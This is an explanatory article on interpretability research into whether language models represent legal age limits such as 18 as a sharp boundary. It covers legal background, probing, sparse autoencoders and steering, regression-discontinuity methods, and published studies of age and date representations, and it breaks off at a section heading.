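# How language models represent legal age limits

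## Legal age limits and the tools for looking inside a model

A legal age limit is an age at which a person's legal status changes, such as 18 for adulthood in most countries or 21 for buying alcohol in the United States. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text that often mentions these limits, and chatbot users often mention their age. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside models, can study how a model represents these limits and whether that representation affects its answers.

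Suppose a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in Austria each tell a chatbot their age and ask whether they can buy a bottle of vodka. Their messages differ by one digit, but the correct answers are opposite because Austria allows spirits from 18. The model's internal states might differ sharply between 17 and 18 in a way they don't between 16 and 17, and that difference might determine the answer. The model might instead represent age as a smooth quantity and arrive at "no" or "yes" only in its last steps. Or it might distinguish sharply between minors and adults without using that distinction in either reply. No published study seems to have moved a stated age across a legal limit while measuring both the model's internal states and its refusals, so there is little direct evidence on which of these happens.

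### How law makes a status out of a number

People age continuously, so legislators have to choose the moment at which someone reaches a legal age. In England and Wales, the *Family Law Reform Act 1969* lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18, and under section 9 a person reaches that age at the start of their birthday. Someone born at 11 p.m. on 5 December 2008 therefore came of age at midnight as 5 December 2026 began, 23 hours short of 18 full years. In the United States, under the rule in the Railroad Retirement Board's *What is My Full Retirement Age*, a person reaches an age the day before their birthday.

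According to *Age of majority*, a guide from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, people gain full legal capacity when they reach majority and are then responsible for the contracts they make. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *The Act Partially Amending the Civil Code (Related to Age of Majority)*, defines the age of majority as the age at which people can conclude a contract without a parent's consent and at which parental authority over them ends. A phone contract signed the day before an 18th birthday can therefore differ in legal force from one signed the next morning, even though the signer's judgment is the same.

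A legal age limit can cause a sudden change in how people behave. *Minimum Legal Drinking Age and the Social Gradient in Binge Drinking* (Ahammer, Bauernschuster and colleagues, 2020) compares Austrian teenagers just below and just above 16, the age at which they can buy beer and wine. Most things about growing up change gradually, so a sudden jump at 16 suggests an effect of the law. The chance of having drunk in the past week jumped by about 12 percentage points, and the chance of a hospital admission for alcohol intoxication by 42 percent. Easier access explains little of this, since roughly 85 percent of those under 16 already thought beer and wine were easy to get. The share of teenagers who considered regular heavy weekend drinking risky also fell at the limit, from 70 to 60 percent. The limit therefore affects attitudes as well as behavior, and models learn from text that people write.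 That is a reason to look for a similar jump in models, though this study is not evidence that one exists.

Legislators also change the limits. When the English change took effect, everyone already between 18 and 21 came of age on the same day. Japan had kept the age of majority at 20 since 1896 and lowered it to 18 on 1 April 2022. In Britain, the government's Representation of the People Bill would give the vote to 16- and 17-year-olds, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026). The UK Parliament's papers on the *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) include peers' amendments to keep the voting age at 18 for elections to the House of Commons, and one to set it at 17, tabled only to probe the choice of 16. Austria, Scotland and Germany have already let people vote at 16 or 17, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on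 Votes at 16* (2026).

Eighteen is still the usual reference point for legal adulthood. Article 1 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child treats everyone under 18 as a child unless they reach majority earlier, and *Age Matters* (2016) counted 196 states that had joined the convention. But there are many exceptions. New Zealand's *Age of Majority Act 1970* sets full age at 20. *Legal Rights of Young Adults* (2026), from the American youth-rights group NYRA, notes that Alabama, Nebraska and Mississippi all set it above 18. Under the text of Alabama's law in Justia's *Age of Majority Designated as 19 Years* (2024), an 18-year-old is a minor but can sign a binding contract.

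The US Congress set the drinking age at 21 indirectly, through highway funding. Under the statute in Justia's *National minimum drinking age* (2024), the federal government withholds 8 percent of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 can lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public. The statute also let states exempt people who were already 18 and buying lawfully when the new limit took effect, so for a while two 19-year-olds in the same state could have different rights. Austria sets different age limits for different types of drink, according to Österreichische Jugendinfos (2025), the country's network of youth information centres. The US rule on children's personal data online defines a child as anyone under 13 (*§ 312.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations).

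According to FRA's *Consent for sexual activity with an adult*, the age of sexual consent varies by country, and about half of EU states make exceptions for partners close in age. Under these exceptions, legal status depends on both partners' ages. Pension ages depend on date of birth under Britain's *Pensions Act 2014* and the US Social Security Administration's rules.

| Status | Limit | Place and date | Source |
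|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 18 | All EU member states | FRA |
| Majority | 19 | Alabama | Justia |
| Majority | 18 (previously 20) | Japan, since 1 April 2022 | Japan's Ministry of Justice |
| Buying alcohol | 21 | United States | Justia |
| Buying alcohol | 16 for beer and wine, 18 for spirits | Austria, nationwide since 2019 | Österreichische Jugendinfos |
| No longer a "child" for online data | 13 | United States | eCFR |
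| Sexual consent | 14 to 18, by country | EU member states, 2017 | FRA |
| State pension | 66 years 1 month to 66 years 11 months | Great Britain, births from 6 April 1960 to 5 March 1961 | *Pensions Act 2014* |
| Full retirement benefit | 67 | United States, births from 1960 | Social Security Administration |

One age therefore corresponds to several legal statuses at once. A 17-year-old Austrian can vote and buy wine, but cannot buy vodka and does not yet have full legal capacity. Place and date matter as much as the act. Before 2019, as Ahammer and colleagues recount, Vienna allowed all alcohol from 16 while most other Austrian states allowed spirits only from 18, so a 17-year-old could buy vodka in Vienna in 2018 but not in 2020. Sometimes age in whole years is not precise enough to determine someone's status. A Briton born on 31 July 1960 reached pension age on 30 November 2026, but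 another born a month later, who is also 66, has to wait until the end of January 2027.

In symbols, a person of age *a* has the status when *a* ≥ *L*(act, place, date), and for pensions *L* also depends on the date of birth. A fixed limit of 18 would be too high for beer in Austria and too low for beer in the United States. To answer such questions correctly, a model needs a limit that varies with context, perhaps with a default of 18 when the conversation gives no context.

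### From the stated age to the reply

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models treat "17" as one token. Others split it into "1" and "7", so 17 and 18 share their first token, while 19 and 20 have no tokens in common. The user may also write "seventeen", or give a birth date from which the model has to calculate the age.

A language model computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand, called an activation. It does this through a stack of layers, commonly dozens. Each layer computes something from the current activations and adds the result to them, so the activation at each token position is a running total, called the residual stream. If *x* is its value on entering layer *l*, its value on leaving is *x* + *f*(*x*, earlier tokens), where *f* is the layer's computation. An early layer might add the information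 that "17" is someone's age rather than a bus number, and a later one might add that the person is young. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and runs again.

In the models behind most chatbots, the activation at a token can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. In the message "I'm 17. Can I buy beer in Graz?", the activations at "17" are therefore the same whether the user goes on to ask about beer, vodka, voting or a phone contract. They can represent "teenager" or "minor", but not the answer, because the act and the place haven't appeared yet. The model has to compare 17 with the relevant limit at "Graz" or later, using information about the age from the earlier position. A researcher who looks only at the age token might or might not find a general boundary between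 minors and adults there, but would miss the comparison with this particular limit.

The last step in the chain is the reply, which may be a refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, withholding the help the user wanted. The chatbot refuses if it declines to discuss alcohol with the 17-year-old at all, but not if it correctly answers that Austrian shops cannot sell them vodka. It may well refuse to help a user of any age get past the shop's identity check. Refusals also reflect developers' own rules, including policies for users under 18, so a change in refusals at 18 need not come from anything the model has learned about law.

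### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for age, they could run the model on thousands of sentences about people of known ages, save the activation *x* at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is as close as possible to the person's age in years. To predict whether the person is an adult, they would instead fit the probability σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

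A similar choice between years and status appears in research on online age checks. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 publications on such checks for children and finds two main ways of treating age: as eligibility against a threshold (52 publications) and as an estimate (37). Researchers who use probes can easily mistake one for the other. If a model's activations represent age as a smooth quantity with nothing special at 18, a classifier trained on the labels "under 18" and "18 or over" will still find a boundary at 18, because the researcher chose that boundary for the labels. It would find one at 23 if the researcher had split the labels there.

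Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of features from a very large set, with only a few active at a time. A common version is trained to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ∑|*fᵢ*|, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction *x̂* of the activation *x* and the second penalises the use of many features *fᵢ* at once. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active and name it. A feature that responded to "underage", to "parental consent" and to 17-year-olds signing leases would be a candidate for a status feature, an internal signal for a legal status as distinct from age in years. The name is the researcher's guess, and the feature might turn out to respond to any mention of teenagers.

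Steering means changing activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. A simple form replaces the activation *x* with *x* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction and α sets the size of the change. For instance, *v* could be the average activation for adults minus the average for children. A more targeted form copies only the activation at the age token from a run with "18" into a run with "17". In the Austrian vodka question, this swap should change "no" to "yes" if the reply depends on that activation. The beer question is a useful control because both ages are above the limit, so a correct answer should stay the same.

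### Encoded information and used information

A successful probe shows that activations encode the user's age, meaning that it can be read from them. This is a modest finding when the user has just typed the number, and it doesn't show whether any later layer uses the information. For example, a chatbot might tell every user, from age 12 to 40, that the drinking age depends on where they live. A probe might recover each user's age almost perfectly from the chatbot's activations even though the age has no influence on the reply.

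Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to show that it uses the age it represents, but both positive and negative results can mislead. A large change along *v* may put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. If the answer flips, the experiment shows that the direction *can* affect the answer, but not that it normally does. If the answer stays the same, the model may still use the age, which may have been copied to later tokens before the edit or represented in another form that the edit didn't change. Swapping activations between two real messages avoids the unnatural states but can still miss the copies.

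Whether a model uses a signal also depends on the question. A signal for "minor" might determine the reply about vodka but have no effect on one about voting. A model may need to work this way because, under Alabama law for example, an 18-year-old is a minor but can sign a binding contract. A model that relied on its "minor" signal to answer a question about that person's lease would get it wrong, even if the signal were perfectly accurate.

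## What a sharp or a smooth boundary would look like

A chatbot could answer the Austrian vodka question correctly at both 17 and 18 in at least four ways. The replies would be the same in each case, but the sharp change would happen in a different place.

The activations might have a step between ages 17 and 18, meaning that they differ by more than a one-year age difference predicts. This larger difference would appear even when the 17- or 18-year-old is mentioned in a sentence about football.

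The activations might instead change smoothly with age. The averages for successive ages would lie along a line, the age curve, with no unusual change at 18. The sharp change in the answer would come from the readout, the later computation that turns an activation into an answer. The readout would be steep, meaning that a small change in the activation could flip the answer. Similarly, a room warms gradually, but a thermostat switches the heating off at a set temperature.

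A model might also compute a status feature from age and context together. After "17", "Graz" and "vodka", this feature would represent "too young to buy this", and the reply would depend on it.

A model might have no threshold variable. In text, "18" often appears near "adult" and "teen" near "underage", so a model could pick the right word by association without comparing an age with a limit.

One model could combine several of these, for instance using association for the American drinking age and a comparison for a limit stated in the prompt. Where researchers measure also matters, because the activations for 17 and 18 have to differ just before the reply, when the next word is "no" in one case and "yes" in the other. A step is evidence of how the model represents age only if it appears earlier, for example at the age token.

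### Two worked examples

Suppose a model represents age as a smooth coordinate *a*, measured in years, and treats the person as an adult with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*a* − 17.5))).

The constant *k* sets how steep the readout is.

| Steepness | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| *k* = 5 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

With *k* = 0.5 the probability takes almost nine years to climb from 0.1 to 0.9, and with *k* = 5 it takes less than one. The coordinate *a* is the same in both cases, so the model does not represent 17 and 18 as different kinds of age, though the answers in the lower row alone might suggest that it does.

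This readout does well on ages in whole years, but ages in months can reveal its errors. At 17 years and 9 months, it gives 0.78 for "adult", three months too early. A model with a sharp boundary exactly at the 18th birthday would not make that mistake.

As an example of a sharp boundary, suppose the activation for age *a* is *a*·*u* + *J*·*v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and *J* is 0 below 18 and 2 from 18 on. From 16 to 17, the activation moves by 1, along *u*. From 17 to 18, it moves by 1 along *u* and 2 along *v*, a total distance of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. From 18 to 19, it moves by 1 again.

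The step is easy to see between neighbouring ages but barely changes the distance between ages that are far apart. For example, the activations for 10 and 25 are √(15² + 2²) ≈ 15.13 apart, compared with 15 without the step.

### Why a probe for adulthood cannot settle it

High accuracy from a probe trained to separate minors from adults does not show that there is a step. In the example with the step, a probe with weights *w* = *u* and constant *b* = −17.5 outputs *a* − 17.5 whether *J* is 2 or always 0, because *v* is perpendicular to *u*. The output is negative up to 17 and positive from 18, so the probe classifies every age correctly with or without the step.

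Perfect accuracy is even easier to reach with real activations. A probe trained on one average activation for each age from 1 to 99 has only 99 points to separate in a space of several thousand dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always separate so few points into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) trained a probe on average activations for the numbers 4 to 20 to separate those below 10 from the rest. The probe was 100 percent accurate at every layer in the main analysis, including layers where pushing the activations along the probe's direction hardly changed the model's comparisons of numbers.

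Random labels are a standard check on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model.

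For legal ages, this random-label control is too weak. A smooth age curve makes any single cutoff easier to learn than random labels, so a probe split at 18 would beat its control even if the model represented no step there. A fairer comparison is the same probe with the split at 15 or 23. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, also requires the probe to beat the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets. When the text states the age, such a classifier can separate the sets perfectly, since a one-line program can read "17" and compare it with 18.

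Probes can still help if researchers train a separate one for each pair of neighbouring ages. If the activations for each age vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best possible classifier tells 16 from 17 with about 69 percent accuracy and, with the step above, 17 from 18 with about 87 percent. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception, in which two stimuli are easier to tell apart when a category boundary lies between them. If the activations vary too little, the comparison can't show the boundary, because accuracy is close to 100 percent for every pair.

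### Spacing and distance matrices

The most direct way to measure a boundary is to compare the distances between neighbouring ages. A researcher averages the activations for each age over many sentences, computes the distance from each average to the next, and divides the distance between 17 and 18 by the typical distance. The ratio is 2.24 in the worked example and would be 1 if there were no step. Cacioli used a similar ratio to look for steps where numbers gain a digit, with 15 as a control because no step should appear there.

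The sentences should be identical except for the age, because the surrounding words also affect the activations. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measures this effect for the days of the week, whose average activations form a ring. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Putting each of the seven days in turn into every text and subtracting the average of the seven versions cut the scatter to 0.23, so most of it had come from the surrounding words.

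Repeating the whole measurement with new sentences also helps, because a spacing ratio of 1.3 at 18 would mean little if a second set of sentences gave 0.9. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) does this for elements of Python code, drawing two sets of prompts from the same distribution and using the disagreement between them as the unit of noise.

Even spacing would not prove that a model treats age as continuous. Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the seven weekday averages and moved the activation along it at a steady speed. In an early layer, this changed the model's output in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. In a late layer, the output changed smoothly. Even so, points between Monday and Tuesday do not seem to represent times such as Monday evening, because steering halfway from one day to the next changed the hour that the model predicted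 for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

The result for days may not carry over to ages, because days are discrete and age is continuous. But a model could still treat 16, 17, 18 and 19 as separate states because people usually give their age in whole years. Only a sharper change between 17 and 18 than between the other neighbouring ages would point to a legal limit. Testing phrases such as "seventeen and a half" would show whether the model represents anything between 17 and 18.

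A second measure uses all pairs of ages at once. The researcher puts the measured distances in a matrix and checks which of two formulas predicts them better. Cacioli's formulas for numbers *x* and *y* are

|log *x* − log *y*| and |log *x* − log *y*| + λ·*B*,

where *B* is 1 if the boundary lies between the two numbers and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes 4 and 5 further apart than 14 and 15. Cacioli set λ to 1 and compared the order of the predicted distances with the order of the measured ones.

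With λ that large, the test can miss a real step. For numbers from 4 to 20 with a boundary at 10, the formula ranks every pair that straddles the boundary above every pair that does not. In the worked example, which uses ages 10 to 25, a ranking like that has a correlation of 0.974 with the true distances, while a ranking by age difference alone reaches 0.997. The smooth formula fits better even though the distance from 17 to 18 is more than twice any other distance between neighbouring ages.

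A regression avoids this by estimating the size of the boundary term. Cacioli also ran one, predicting distances from log-distance and then adding *B* to see how much more variation the regression explained. In the worked example, squared distances work best because they equal the squared age difference, plus exactly 4 if the pair is on opposite sides of 18. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that real age curves bend. This is a problem because pairs on opposite sides of 18 also tend to be further apart in age, so the boundary term can absorb errors in the assumed shape of the curve. Running the same regression with false limits at 15 and 23 would show how large that effect is.

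### Borrowing a method from economics

Ahammer and colleagues measured the jump in Austrian teenagers' drinking at 16 with regression discontinuity, a method common in economics that Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, review. In its simplest form, for a limit of 18, the researcher fits

*Y* = *c* + τ*D* + α(age − 18) + γ*D*(age − 18) + error,

where *Y* is the outcome and *D* is 1 from the 18th birthday on and 0 before it. This fits one straight line on each side of the limit, and τ is the vertical gap between them at 18. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, used the method at the American limit of 21. The number of days on which people drink rose by 21 percent there, and the death rate by 9 percent.

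With a language model, *Y* could be the probability of "no" or the position of the activation along some direction. The method finds a large jump in the answers of the model with *k* = 5, even though the coordinate *a* has none. Only an estimate on the activations can distinguish a step in the representation from a steep readout. The researcher also has to choose the direction without using the labels "minor" and "adult", because those labels could impose a boundary at 18.

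Whole-year ages make false jumps more likely. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, used the wages of American men aged 16 to 64 to test for the effect of an imaginary treatment at age 40. Average wages change smoothly through 40, so the correct estimate is zero. Straight lines fitted to ages 35 to 45 gave a drop of under 1 percent, but lines fitted to all ages gave a drop of about 13 percent because wages follow a curve. In samples of 10,000 men, the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained zero 96 percent of the time with the narrow age range and almost never with the full range.

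Researchers who study models are especially prone to this error because they can generate as many sentences as they like. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a fitted line of the wrong shape. Using a narrow range of ages helps, as does writing ages in months, which is how Ahammer and colleagues recorded them for Austrian teenagers.

### What else changes at 18

Regression discontinuity gives the effect of a law only if nothing else jumps at the same age. Ahammer and colleagues therefore checked Austria's other age limits. Teenagers could ride a moped at 15 and drive a car at 18, but neither limit interferes with a study of 16. They could also legally smoke at 16 at the time, but smoking showed no jump. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured American drivers, warns that people may leave education or start full-time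 work around 21, which could also change their drinking.

In experiments on language models, the researcher decides which side of an age limit each sentence falls on by writing the age into it. With other cutoffs, the people affected can sometimes influence which side they fall on. Singh and Stewart (2025), in *Placebo Discontinuity Design*, discuss schools that have to split a class once a year group exceeds 40 pupils. Capable heads may recruit a few extra pupils to get the second class, so schools just above 40 may be better run than those just below.

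But "17" and "18" also differ as text. Age ratings and notices such as "18+" probably make "18" more common than "17" in writing about age, and a model may represent common tokens differently for reasons unrelated to law. Round numbers are also unusually frequent, and 20 lies between 18 and 21, the two limits that matter most here. The first digit also changes between 19 and 20. According to Cacioli, Gemma and Qwen models split two-digit numbers into two tokens while Llama 3 keeps common ones whole, so testing both kinds of model would show how much the results depend on the split. Even so, an effect at 20 could influence the estimates at 18 and 21. Cacioli suspected a similar influence from 100 in the small effects at a control position of 150.

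One remedy is to also measure "18" where it isn't an age. Wilam compares a word used as a Python keyword with the same word inside a comment or a name, and subtracts one reading from the other. A study of age limits could use "18 kilometres" or "bus 18" for the comparison. If the distance from 17 to 18 is just as unusual for bus numbers as for ages, the cause is the number rather than adulthood.

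### Moving the limit and hiding the number

The better remedy is to move the limit and keep the ages the same. Economists call the corresponding method difference-in-discontinuities, and Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024) set out its assumptions formally in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) illustrates it with municipalities whose fiscal rules differed on either side of a cutoff in 2001 but were the same in 2000. The jump at the cutoff in 2000 cannot come from the rules, so researchers subtract it from the jump in 2001.

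For a model, the calculation is the jump at 18 when the limit is 18, minus the jump at 18 when the limit is 21. The frequency and tokenisation of "18" are the same in both contexts, so their effect cancels unless it depends on the context. The prompt has to state the limit before the age, so that the activation at the age token can depend on the limit. The limit should also be written in words, because otherwise the model may respond to "18" appearing twice and not to the person having reached the limit.

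Indirect ages test whether the digits matter. "Two years older than Ann, who is 16" means 18 without containing "18".

| Possibility | If the limit moves from 18 to 21 | If the age is indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the activations | The step stays between 17 and 18 | The step remains if it depends on age and disappears if it depends on the digits |
| Smooth curve, steep readout | The spacing stays even, and the answer flips between 20 and 21 | The same, once the model has worked out the age |
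| Status feature | The feature switches between 20 and 21 | The feature switches at the same age, after the words that determine it |
| Word associations | The answer still changes around 18, unless text links 21 to the activity | The answer follows the words present, such as "16" |

The American drinking age is a poor choice for this test because so much text mentions 21 and drinking together that a model could answer correctly by association alone. An invented rule, such as a minimum age of 23 for hiring a boat, is harder to answer that way. So is a question about a 19-year-old described as a "teenager", because the word suggests a minor even though a 19-year-old is an adult in most countries.

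Wurgaft and colleagues provide a usable design for testing ages that are given indirectly. Their prompts give one person's age and how many years older a second person is, and the researchers average the activations by the correct answer. Many different sums lead to 18, so the average depends less on any particular digits. If a prompt uses a birth date instead, it has to include the full date and today's date, because someone born in 2008 could be 17 or 18 during most of 2026. A school grade is even less precise. American twelfth-graders are usually 17 or 18, so the grade can be used to test associations but not to locate a limit between those two ages.

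A feature that is active at 18 isn't necessarily a status feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders often cover a smooth curve with many features, each active on a short stretch of it. A feature for ages 17 to 19 could be one of these, with others for 14 to 16 and 20 to 23. A status feature for being allowed to buy vodka would still be active at 40, and for a 19-year-old it would be active in Vienna but not in Chicago.

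## How models lay out ages in their activations

The best published evidence of how a language model lays out ages comes from arithmetic problems. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, problems such as "Alice is 12 years old. Bob is 5 years older than Alice" and asked how old Bob is. The activations for Bob's age lie in age order along a curve, and moving an activation along the curve changes the model's answer to each successive age. The researchers report no test of whether anything unusual happens at 18.

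### The age curve

Alice's age ranged from 1 to 99 and the difference from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the 909 prompts with answers between 10 and 100. Each prompt ends with "Bob is", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token, after layer 28 of 32, just before the model names the age. Almost every answer comes from ten different sums, so the average activation for 18 covers 17 + 1, 16 + 2 and so on down to 8 + 10.

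They reduced each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Then they averaged the activations for each answer and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through the 91 averages. The spline would be smooth wherever the averages lay, so its smoothness isn't evidence for or against a representation of legal limits. A step at 18 would appear only as a longer stretch of curve between 17 and 18.

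A second curve describes the model's answers. For each prompt, the model gives a probability to every age from 10 to 100, and the researchers put all other tokens into one extra category. They averaged these lists for each correct answer and measured the distance between two lists *p* and *q* as

*d* = √(1 − Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*)),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. Suppose the model gives 90 percent to 17 and 10 percent to 18 when the answer is 17, and the reverse when it is 18. The distance is then √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63. If the model never confused the two ages, it would be 1. The output curve therefore records how readily the model confuses neighbouring ages when it adds, which has no obvious connection with adulthood.

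Distances between pairs of ages along the age curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between the same activations had a correlation of only 0.36 with distances along the output curve. The age curve must therefore bend a great deal, so ages that are far apart along it can be fairly close in a straight line.

### Moving along the curve

To test whether the model uses its position on the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues picked 50 random pairs of ages and moved from the first age's average activation to the second's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step, they inserted the new activation at the last token of 16 prompts and let the model finish its computation.

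Probability passed from each age to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between ages that are not neighbours on the straight line. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers calculated −ln Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*) at each of 50 stages, where *p* is the model's output and *q* is the nearest point on the output curve, and added up the values. The total was 5.21 along the age curve and 13.49 on the straight line. This works out to an overlap per stage of roughly 0.90 on the curve and 0.76 on the line, where 1 is a perfect match.

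The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers replaced only the 64 components of each prompt's activation when following the curve, but the whole activation when following the straight line. This may explain some of the difference. Still, the experiment shows that position on the age curve affects which age the model outputs.

They also worked backwards from the outputs. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two ages and searched for a path of activations that would produce them, starting with a straight line that they could bend at ten points. For ages, the path matched the age curve with an *R²* of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. The match was much better in the three other tasks, which used weekdays, months and letters.

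| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from natural outputs, along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Deviation from natural outputs, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match with the activation curve (*R²*), path fitted to outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
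| Match with the activation curve (*R²*), straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The match may be weaker for ages because of limits in the search. One published path runs from 36 to 91, so the search had to trace a route past the 54 ages in between with ten adjustable points. The weaker match may also mean that activations well away from the age curve can produce much the same answers, in which case the curve is not the only route through the ages.

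### What a correlation of 0.999 can hide

A single wide gap has very little effect on a correlation over thousands of pairs. If all 91 ages are evenly spaced on both curves, except for a wider gap between 17 and 18 on the age curve, the correlation is 0.9999 when that gap is twice the usual width, 0.999 at four times and 0.990 at ten times. Only 664 of the 4,095 pairs straddle the gap, and in most of those the two ages are already decades apart. If the output curve had the same wide gap, the correlation would be perfect.

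The published steering score has the same weakness, because it averages over 50 random pairs, of which only about eight would cross from 17 to 18.

Where researchers measure activations also matters, because activations just before the reply have to differ if the replies do. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished working out the age. That suits their question, but we can learn little from it about how the model represents a 17-year-old before it has to answer.

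In all these tasks, the answer is the quantity itself. To apply an age limit, a model has to use the age to reach a different answer, such as "no". The researchers leave such intermediate quantities, along with refusals, to future work. Their results fit a smooth age curve with a steep readout just as well as they fit a curve with a moderate step at 18.

It isn't clear why ages lie on such a curve. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an account of the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire, traces the ring of weekdays to training text, where "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days. If the same is true of ages, a step at 18 would depend on whether text about 17-year-olds differs more from text about 18-year-olds than from text about 16-year-olds. Laws and age ratings might well create that difference, but the experiments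 did not test where the curves come from.

### The same date, two questions

Research on dates comes closer to how a legal limit turns a number into a category. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models the birthdays of three people and then asked different questions about them, including one about order, such as who is the oldest, and one about who was born in a given season.

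One method tests whether activations fit a shape that the researcher proposes. For a circle, the researcher specifies how far apart any two dates would be on it. For clusters, the distance is 0 between dates in the same season and 1 otherwise. The method then looks for a three-dimensional projection of the activations that reproduces those distances, and scores the fit on held-out examples.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the activations at the date formed a circle. At the end of the prompt, their shape depended on the question. In all eight model versions tested, a circle fitted best for questions about order (counting a variant of the circle as a circle), and clusters fitted best for questions about seasons. The activations for times of day changed in much the same way when the question was about the phase of the day. A model could represent ages similarly, with a smooth curve at the age and, later in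 the prompt, two groups for minors and adults if the question depends on that distinction.

But the clusters are weaker evidence than they look. Like a probe for adulthood, the method is given the categories in advance, so it might separate the seasons even if the dates still form a circle in other directions. Random labels fitted badly, but false seasons that each start six weeks late would be a harder control. Clusters also fitted very well in models that could not answer the question. The chat version of Qwen2.5 3B had the best fit but chose the right person only 26 percent of the time, below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three names.

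There is better evidence that models use the information at the date. Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to Llama 3.2 3B's first-layer activations at the date. Accuracy fell even when they restricted the noise to the two dimensions their method had picked out. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect unless the subspaces had about 100 dimensions or more. Noise in later layers reduced accuracy less, perhaps because information about the date had already reached other tokens.

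### Years that the prompt never states

Models also represent quantities that do not appear in the text. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, giving the model only a title and its creator. An ordinary probe predicts the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe also searches for other functions of the year that a linear probe can read. In simplified form, it chooses *f*, *w* and *b* to minimise

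Σ(*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w*·*xᵢ* − *b*)² + penalties,

where *zᵢ* is the year and *xᵢ* the activation. The function *f* must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise the probe could succeed by making *f* zero everywhere. One penalty discourages large weights and the other discourages sharp bends in *f*. The probe then repeats the search for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The first function was close to the year itself. Modell rotated the top five functions so that each was near zero for most years, and found that they then roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The rotation favours functions active over a short stretch of years, and a smooth curve would provide such functions too, so this result need not mean that the model has a boundary at 1980.

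If researchers applied this probe to ages, its penalty on bends would tend to blur a jump at 18. They could add a candidate function that is 0 below 18 and 1 from 18 on, exempt it from the penalty, and check whether it improves predictions on new sentences. A function that jumps at 15 or 23 instead should then improve them less.

Modell also added vectors at the last token of the title to steer the model towards chosen years. This had some success in changing the release year that the model gave later in the prompt. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from about layer 20 on. An experiment that changes a person's age before the model compares it with a limit would probably also have to intervene at an early layer.

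### A quantity encoded one way and read another

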